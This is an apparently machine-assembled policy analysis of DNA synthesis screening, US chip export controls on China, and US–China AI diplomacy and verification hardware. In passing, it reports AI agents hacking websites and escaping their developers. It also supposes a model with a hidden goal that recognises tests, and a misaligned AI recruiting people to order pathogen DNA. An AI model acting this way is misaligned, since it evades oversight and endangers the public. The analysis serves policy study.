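The November policy still doesn't bind suppliers that sell only to privately funded customers. NTI wants Congress to cover them, and two bipartisan bills would partly do so. S. 3741, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 and Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, is narrower. Both were still pending in mid-November, when NTI was already looking to the next Congress to pass a law. A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar requirements within the state.

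Congress has had outside encouragement to require screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and former officials in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. Large DNA suppliers also want a law. They have a commercial reason, since they already pay for screening and a law would make their competitors pay too. Hopkins says industry support is one reason the policy has gained momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves. For instance, a law could set paperwork requirements that large suppliers meet easily and small ones can't afford.

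Even a national law would not cover suppliers abroad. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and an attacker could order from any country where screening is weak. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, but companies that don't sell to US laboratories would have less reason to do so.

### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

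Suppliers that do screen may miss a dangerous order because most screening software compares orders with known threats. AI design tools can propose proteins that might do the same thing as a known toxin while resembling it less.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether screening tools that DNA suppliers use could detect redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They used openly available design software to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 such proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the tools. The whole test took place on computers. The tools didn't detect the redesigned sequences reliably, and some performed much worse than others. After software updates, they detected on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work like the originals.

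The companies shipped their updates before the paper appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. The researchers didn't show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The 97% is the detection rate for designs that a computer predicted would work, and many of the remaining 3% may not work. The rate also doesn't measure how well screening would catch designs made with future tools.

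This partly supports the technical-first argument, because researchers found the gap and largely closed it without waiting for a law. But their research was on screening, not alignment, and they could not make suppliers install an update or screen orders at all. Under the November policy, NIST can test whether certified suppliers catch dangerous orders, which gives those suppliers a reason to keep their software up to date.

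### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Screening DNA orders would matter less for AI policy if AI gave would-be attackers little practical help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). However, a model that answers such questions well may not help someone make an experiment work, and few studies had tested whether it does.

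*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

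Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from AI greatly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

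Other measures favoured AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a model fitted after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because this analysis was not planned in advance, it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit more than none.

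Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined over the eight weeks. One reason may be the frequent errors in the models' advice, which researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they studied the transcripts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. These errors make the null result less reassuring for later models, which can give better advice. Better advice might not have helped much if the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill. The models in the trial were already more than a year old when the White House issued its policy.

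The trial therefore doesn't show that AI had made biological attacks much easier by 2025, and it can't show whether AI had done so by late 2026. Screening is useful either way, since people could misuse synthetic DNA long before chatbots existed. It becomes more valuable if AI enables more people to use the DNA once they have it.

### Could the models refuse instead?

AI companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers that block what the training misses. This technical work could stop an attacker before they order any DNA. It might also prevent harm that screening can't. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and models could refuse to help with those too. If every capable model refused reliably, screening would add little protection against amateurs who depend on AI.

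But refusals protect against misuse only while a model's developer keeps control of it. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing. The company can't see what the copy is doing or withdraw it. ChinaTalk makes this point about China, where more developers release their models openly. Theft of the weights creates the same problem, and Christiano thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent it.

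Participants in the trial used models with their classifiers switched off, as an attacker with stolen weights might. The weak results are therefore mildly reassuring about the risk from stolen copies of mid-2025 models, but they don't measure how well refusals work.

If openly released models reach a dangerous level of skill a year after the best closed ones, reliable refusals by the closed models would still delay the danger by about a year, roughly as long as the November policy takes to come into full force. After that, a supplier could reject an order even if the customer's AI model had complied with every request.

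The evidence supports a weaker claim than Locke_USA's. Policy seems necessary to reach suppliers that won't screen voluntarily. After 17 years of a shared industry protocol, the companies that follow it are asking for a law to cover the rest. Policy wasn't needed to start screening, which suppliers did on their own, or to fix the software.

Screening could also obstruct a misaligned AI. To obtain a pathogen, the AI would need someone to make the DNA, and a supplier that verified its customers might notice that no credible person had placed the order. The AI might then recruit a real scientist to order for it, which Christiano's warning about human allies makes plausible, or choose a supplier that didn't check.

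## US controls on chip exports to China

Like DNA screening, export controls on chips restrict something physical. Developers train and run advanced AI on thousands of specialised chips, and most of the best ones come from one American company, Nvidia. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Supporters say the controls give American developers a lead, and therefore time to make their systems safe. Critics say the controls intensify the race that leads developers to neglect safety.

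### What the rules restrict

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to send China any chip that met two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training spreads the work over many chips. BIS also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

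Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on a chip's processing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), and on how densely the chip packs that power. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US began requiring a licence for them too in April 2025.

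The 2023 rule also covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule was not explicit about whether this included renting. It therefore seemed that a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could pay to use one in a Malaysian data centre.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, on terms that depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce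 the rule.

### The H200 and the November 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters that month mainly used chips of the same generation, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the US, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

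Chips approved for export were slow to reach China. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing was limiting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

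On 16 November BIS released a rule on renting access to chips. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100, the H200's predecessor, has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

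The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of that generation of chips there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. In early December 2026, BIS could still license H200 exports, but China was restricting imports. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

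### Where the expertise came from

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank where Horizon's director once worked, opened in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, showed how much China depended on chipmaking machines from the US, Japan and the Netherlands. They argued that these countries should restrict exports of the machines to China so that it would keep needing chips from democracies.

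Several people from CSET then joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, became a White House adviser on technology and national security, but left to run the RAND Corporation before the October 2022 rule came out. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, led the technology staff of the National Security Council. Khan worked at the council and at the Commerce Department.

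These moves are documented, but their effect on the rule is an inference. Before Khan and Flynn published, the first Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, in 2019, and had pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so some kind of control was likely even without CSET. CSET's research probably had more influence on which controls the government chose, because an official who wants to restrict a supply chain needs to know which machines nobody else can make. Even so, the 2022 rule went beyond the strategy Khan and Flynn had proposed by cutting off almost every Chinese buyer from the best chips.

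The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the November 2026 rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job after reports of an affair with a woman whom US authorities were investigating over possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that the rule was the latest sign of the scandal's influence on policy.

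In October, before the scandal, the Institute for Progress called for tighter limits on renting chips, and IAPS, whose fellowship trains people for AI policy, wanted stronger checks on who rents them, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The November rule does both. This looks like a policy window in Kingdon's sense, because a stalled proposal was ready when the scandal changed the politics. But no public document shows which think tank's work the officials used, and members of Congress had also been pressing for similar rules.

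### Chips smuggled and rented

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about a third of China's computing power. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, whatever chip provides it. The estimate combines two methods. Epoch added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell.

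The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The two estimates roughly agree, but CNAS's estimate inspired half of Epoch AI's method, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

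By 2026, renting chips was at least as important as smuggling them. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that China rented 24% of its AI computing power and smuggled another 22%. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth of China's total AI computing power, but a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in large clusters.

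Chinese developers agree that they need these chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When the renting rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both men had some reason to emphasise the shortage, since it also excuses a weak model. But ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, which supports what the two men said.

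The effect of the November rule depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would put China's supply for training advanced models a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. To get the six months in the article's title, the US would have to stop about half. The rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, and ByteDance both recommends videos and builds advanced models. Some operators may also find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers.

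In 2025 the US had only eight export-control officers to check compliance across the whole world, and one of them covered South-East Asia. According to an indictment, an officer who visited a warehouse in December to inspect a company's servers was shown dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. Mint reports that new money from Congress should raise the number of officers to 20 by the end of 2026. Because the US has already adopted the controls, a dozen more officers may help more than another study recommending them.

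### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most common estimate is that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Researchers score models from both countries on dozens of tests, combine the results into an index, and calculate how long ago the best American model had the best Chinese model's current score. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses this figure and adds that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

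Other measures give different impressions. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey for investors, cites a ranking based on users' preferences in which the best Chinese model trailed by only 2.7% in March 2026. It also cites a US-British assessment that found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, well behind the latest American models at hacking. The hacking result is better evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a user comparing two answers to an everyday question may not notice a difference that matters in a cyberattack.

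Export controls don't explain the whole gap between American and Chinese AI companies. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and that leading Chinese companies pay researchers about an eighth of what leading American companies pay. American companies might therefore be ahead even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

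The gap would be larger if Chinese developers did not learn from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better model. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power would give the US a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the renting rule could add to the US lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If China lost all its rented chips, which make up a third of what it can use for advanced training, the advantage would rise to 24-fold. That is another 0.58 of a doubling, which would add 1.9 months to the lead, or about one month after accounting for distillation. The calculation is crude and treats the loss as happening once, although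 China had expected rented chips to supply about half its growth in 2027. It does show that a six-month delay in computing power delays models by less than six months.

### What a lead is worth

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the case that export controls help safety. Qian quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects will otherwise pull ahead. A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. But David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same figures. He put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

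Suppose an American company finishes a model six months before any Chinese competitor could match it. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that each month of testing has a 30% chance of revealing the goal in time to fix it. These numbers are invented to help compare ways of using the lead.

| What the company does | Lead left at release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model |
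| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases at once, with a six-month lead | 6 months | 20% |
| Tests for one month, with a six-month lead | 5 months | 14% |
| Tests for five months, with a six-month lead | 1 month | 3.4% |
| Tests for one month, with a twelve-month lead | 11 months | 14% |

Extending a company's lead from six months to twelve does not improve safety if the company still tests for only one month, and the lead does not improve safety at all if the company skips testing to start on its next model sooner.

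The benefit also depends on how good the tests are. If the model can recognise a test, as Christiano warns, each month of testing might have only a 5% chance of exposing the hidden goal. Five months would reduce the danger from 20% to 15.5%. Better alignment research would make the same lead more valuable by improving the tests.

If a company with a six-month lead tests a model for five months before releasing it, it is then only one month ahead, and it can't take as long over its next model unless the lead grows again. Waiting does keep competitors from distilling the model, because the public can't use it yet. Theft would remove that advantage, and ChinaTalk warns that cutting off China's chips may increase attempts to steal American models.

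When people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make the US more comfortable about slowing down, she asked how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of development. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful, arguing that evidence of China's dependence on American chips might persuade people that the US can safely slow down. But if the obstacle is fear rather than the size of the lead, as Qian thinks, extending the lead by another month won't remove it.

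Controls can reduce misuse even if American companies never slow down, because most leading Chinese developers release their best models openly. If controls delay a dangerous model by a few months, companies get more time to repair their software and DNA suppliers to prepare for the new screening rules.

### Do the controls feed the race?

The November rule could speed up American AI as well as slow down Chinese AI. Companies have spent more than $30 billion building data centres in Malaysia and nearby countries, largely for Chinese customers. Mint expects American companies to take over much of that capacity. This would widen America's lead, but also give American developers more computing power before anyone has shown they will use it safely. A rule designed mainly for safety might have attached conditions to that capacity, such as a minimum testing period.

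The official aims are broader than safety. BIS says it wants to protect national security while promoting American technology abroad. Trump's H200 policy allowed sales to China in return for a tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said that this policy, together with growing interest in restricting cloud access, sent mixed signals about US goals. None of these aims requires American companies to test their models for longer.

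Chinese policy may also harden in response. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). AI Central, a newsletter, argues that each American reversal taught Chinese planners that they couldn't rely on American chips. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China was trying to build nearly the entire chip supply chain at home. If it succeeds, the US will lose the ability to slow Chinese AI, and perhaps some leverage in negotiations over safety. Hostility also matters, because in the race model, doubling the leader's advantage allows no extra safety if enmity also doubles.

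Supporters reply that China was already seeking independence. It set up its first national fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the controls. It also limited imports of the H200 chip after Trump approved its export, which suggests that access to American chips would not have ended the effort. China is also not close to independence. David Feith, who worked on technology policy for Trump's National Security Council in early 2025, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the US in 2026. The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which favours stricter controls, but Epoch AI also finds that Huawei's output is small.

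American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes a middle position. It points out that Western technology controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc but did not stop it, and concludes that the US should expect no more from its chip controls. A delay can still be worth having if the dangerous period is short. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, as Christiano does, has more reason than someone who expects it in 2050 to accept controls that lead to Chinese self-sufficiency in the 2030s.

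When Chinese companies rent from foreign data centres, the US can also see some of what they are doing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that this, along with market share and future leverage, might be why Washington had left renting unregulated. The US has no such view of chips smuggled into China, so a badly enforced rule could leave it knowing less about Chinese AI without slowing it much.

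The criticism that the controls intensify a race is therefore plausible but hard to test. American and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to compete before 2022, and nobody can observe how Beijing would have behaved without the controls. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker criticism that the controls do little for alignment unless someone uses the time they gain.

### What lasts when the president changes

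The AI Diffusion Rule came out less than a week before Biden left office, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later. Most of the people who had worked on chip policy under Biden left government. One of them, Chris McGuire, now criticises chip policy from outside, and called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips approved for China were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. Feith, a Trump appointee, also lost his job in April 2025, less than three months after Trump took office, so the change of party does not explain every departure.

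Experts who stay in government can also be overruled. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people familiar with the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. A licensing officer who understands what a chip can do has little influence if the president has already promised the sale. Huang's access to Trump seems to have mattered more than any analysis. Trump helped Huang get his job back within 11 days of losing it, which made ChinaTalk doubt that the Commerce Department would enforce the new rule.

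Some of the earlier work survived. Trump never allowed Nvidia to sell China its Blackwell chips, although the company asked. The measure of processing power that BIS adopted in 2023 still determines which chips need a licence, and the November 2026 rule uses it to set the limit on renting. Officials who opposed Biden's policy kept his administration's definitions, probably because replacing them would have been a lot of work for little benefit. Think tanks continued to estimate how many chips China was renting, so estimates were available when the White House wanted a rule.

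A law would be harder to reverse. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power as a service did not fall under its export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale therefore sees the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's powers, which data centre operators might challenge in court. In late November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects the administration to settle somewhere between strict enforcement and making deals with China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers.

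## US–China talks on AI and the means to verify a deal

Three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, by the Chinese account, the two leaders promised to cooperate more on AI. Unlike chip controls, which can slow only one country, an agreement could slow both, provided each government could verify that the other was complying.

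### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, formerly of CSET, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Little seems to have followed, and a year later Helen Toner of CSET told Wiblin that the two governments were "barely talking".

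In the summer of 2026, AI agents gave the two governments a more urgent reason to talk. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

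Negotiators from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington. The two leaders then agreed to set up the line and to hold a regular dialogue, which would next meet by November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

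A hotline needs someone to answer it, and both sides need to agree on when to use it. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer on each side. If China wants a warning about any AI-assisted intrusion but the US plans to call only about agents that have escaped their developer, China may think the US is hiding an incident when it doesn't call.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he also mentioned the incident channel but did not say whether it was working. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Apparently, neither government had published an account of that round by early December.

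The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added a broader promise about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes this. The Chinese account mentions only keeping AI under human control. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day, without saying what they would be.

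After two and a half years, the two governments had published one principle about nuclear weapons and promised a hotline. AI policy specialists probably deserve little credit for this. Finance and trade officials ran the 2026 talks, both presidents wanted agreements to announce, and the danger of OpenAI's runaway agents was obvious to non-specialists. Specialists could do more about Wu's questions. Someone has to define an incident and decide what evidence a caller must provide, and vague answers could make the hotline useless in the first real emergency.

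### What the scientists contributed

Scientists have also met without their governments. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in 2023 and has brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on how to verify that developers respect such limits.

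These meetings show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on what to fear. One took place two months before the Geneva talks and another two months before the statement on nuclear weapons, but the timing doesn't show that they influenced either. Outsiders know about the meetings mainly from published statements, which leave out any points the participants disputed. The organisers also have reason to emphasise the meetings' influence. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held a separate series on AI and national security since 2019, and the officials who drafted the nuclear statement may have drawn on it, but neither government has published anything that would settle whether they did.

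### What moves Beijing

Julian Gewirtz, a historian who was senior director for China and Taiwan on Biden's National Security Council, thinks any agreement has to start from what the Chinese Communist Party cares about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said its main concern is the security of its own rule. When Chinese officials warn of extreme "loss-of-control risks", they mean losing political control as well as control of AI systems. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore agree to the same sentence about human control but mean different things by it. For example, Beijing might consider a system out of control if it helped citizens evade censorship, even if its American developer thought it was working normally.

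Gewirtz thinks Beijing's own sense of the danger AI poses within China is most likely to change its approach. He ranks American regulation of AI at home second, because it would be a "costly signal" that Washington takes the danger seriously. He names Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as the biggest influence on Beijing's thinking about AI risk in the past year or so, because it heightened existing fears about American hacking. Since that fear is about what the US might do with AI, it could lead China to build a similar model as easily as to negotiate.

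If Gewirtz is right about costly signals, a law that regulates only American companies could do more for diplomacy than another summit. The Trump administration has mostly sent the opposite signal. Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence in the same week as the promise of joint guardrails.

Gewirtz says outsiders can see little of what happens in Beijing. Many Chinese AI companies expect AGI, but he says the government has been much less focused on it. This may be changing, and he would look for material evidence, such as the government centralising computing power or buying more of the Nvidia chips it has rationed. In late November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By Gewirtz's test, the government had not yet clearly shifted its focus,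 although a government that did expect AGI soon might also refuse American chips to avoid depending on them.

He would begin with issues that each country has its own reasons to address, such as keeping control of AI systems, and build from there. This avoids the hardest problem in diplomacy, trusting a rival to act against its interests. A pause in training would require that trust.

### Why a pause needs verification

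A country that secretly kept training during a pause could gain a decisive lead. Let g be the value of cheating without getting caught, c the cost of getting caught, and p the chance of getting caught. Cheating then loses more than it gains on average when

pc > (1 − p)g, which is the same as p > g/(g + c).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter it. If reaching superintelligence first is worth ten times the penalty, they need to catch about 91%. The formula is only an illustration, and it leaves out fear. A government that would prefer to comply may still cheat if it can't check on its rival, because it expects the rival to cheat.

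Some agreements need much less checking than others.

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | How it could check in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | Whether the other side answers and tells the truth | By using it |
| Human control of military decisions | How a rival's secret command systems work | No public method |
| Shutting down large data centres | Whether the buildings are using power | Satellites, electricity records, inspectors |
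| Ending training but keeping AI services running | What the chips are computing | Prototypes only |

An agreement to halt only the training of new models would disrupt the least, since hospitals and companies could keep using existing ones. But it would be hard to verify, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one.

### Rerunning the work

Amodo Design, a British hardware laboratory, is building a tool for verifying such a deal. Tom Milton, who heads the laboratory, described the pilot to 80,000 Hours.

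1. The two sides agree which model a cluster of chips may run.
2. A separate "verifier" server repeats the cluster's work with that model. If the answers match, the cluster was running the model it was supposed to run.
3. The verifier checks that the agreed model can explain all the data entering and leaving the cluster. Secret training would normally require many machines to exchange large amounts of data, and the declared work would not account for it.

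For example, if an operator claims that its cluster answered a million questions, the verifier can ask the same model some of those questions and compare the replies. In October 2026, Anthropic reported having a related prototype that checks whether the answers its users receive come from a specific set of model weights.

Such a check covers only the data centres that inspectors know about, and nobody would willingly declare smuggled chips. A developer could also save a permitted model's answers and use them to train another model elsewhere. The verifier also needs a copy of the model, so each country would worry that the other's inspectors would steal it. The engineers therefore have to convince both governments that the equipment detects cheating and can't be used for spying.

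### Fifty engineers

Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on verifying how AI chips are used. Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people in AI safety organisations in 2025, more than 20 times as many. By contrast, the US spent billions of dollars on Project Vela, its Cold War programme to detect nuclear tests. Engineers have to design custom verification hardware, test its security, let both sides try to break into it, manufacture it and win the trust of people who suspect each other. If the US and China agreed to a pause next month, Milton says, the only way to confirm it would be to shut data centres down entirely.

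Milton runs a company that would benefit from more money for verification, so he has a reason to stress the shortage. His claim is also too strong if it applies to every kind of limit, because inspectors could live inside a few large data centres, and intelligence agencies might catch a big violation without any new hardware. But the claim seems about right for a pause that both governments would have to trust from the first day. Fellowships address a different shortage. A Horizon fellow who can brief a senator on AI can't necessarily design a tamper-proof server, though the 50 engineers would need other people to persuade a government to install one.

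### What the experts of 1946 supplied

Efforts to control nuclear weapons after the Second World War are a useful test of whether prepared experts matter. In January 1946, Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson began work on an American proposal. A small group under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, wrote most of it in about two months. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer taught the others how a bomb is made, and the group used this to work out what a treaty could check.

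The group concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium mines and reactors could supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for, so inspectors would not have to judge its motives. People who didn't understand the physics could hardly have made this proposal.

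Bernard Baruch, whom Dafoe blames for distorting the plan, presented it to the United Nations. He added a demand that no country be able to veto punishments for violations. The US would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Stalin probably would have rejected the plan even from a better advocate. In August 1945, months before the group met, he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949.

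The experts supplied a workable way to verify an agreement but could not make both governments want one. Their preparation also had little to do with policy training. Oppenheimer could advise on controlling the bomb because he had led the laboratory that built it. This case supports sending technical people into government but is weaker evidence for training generalists long in advance.

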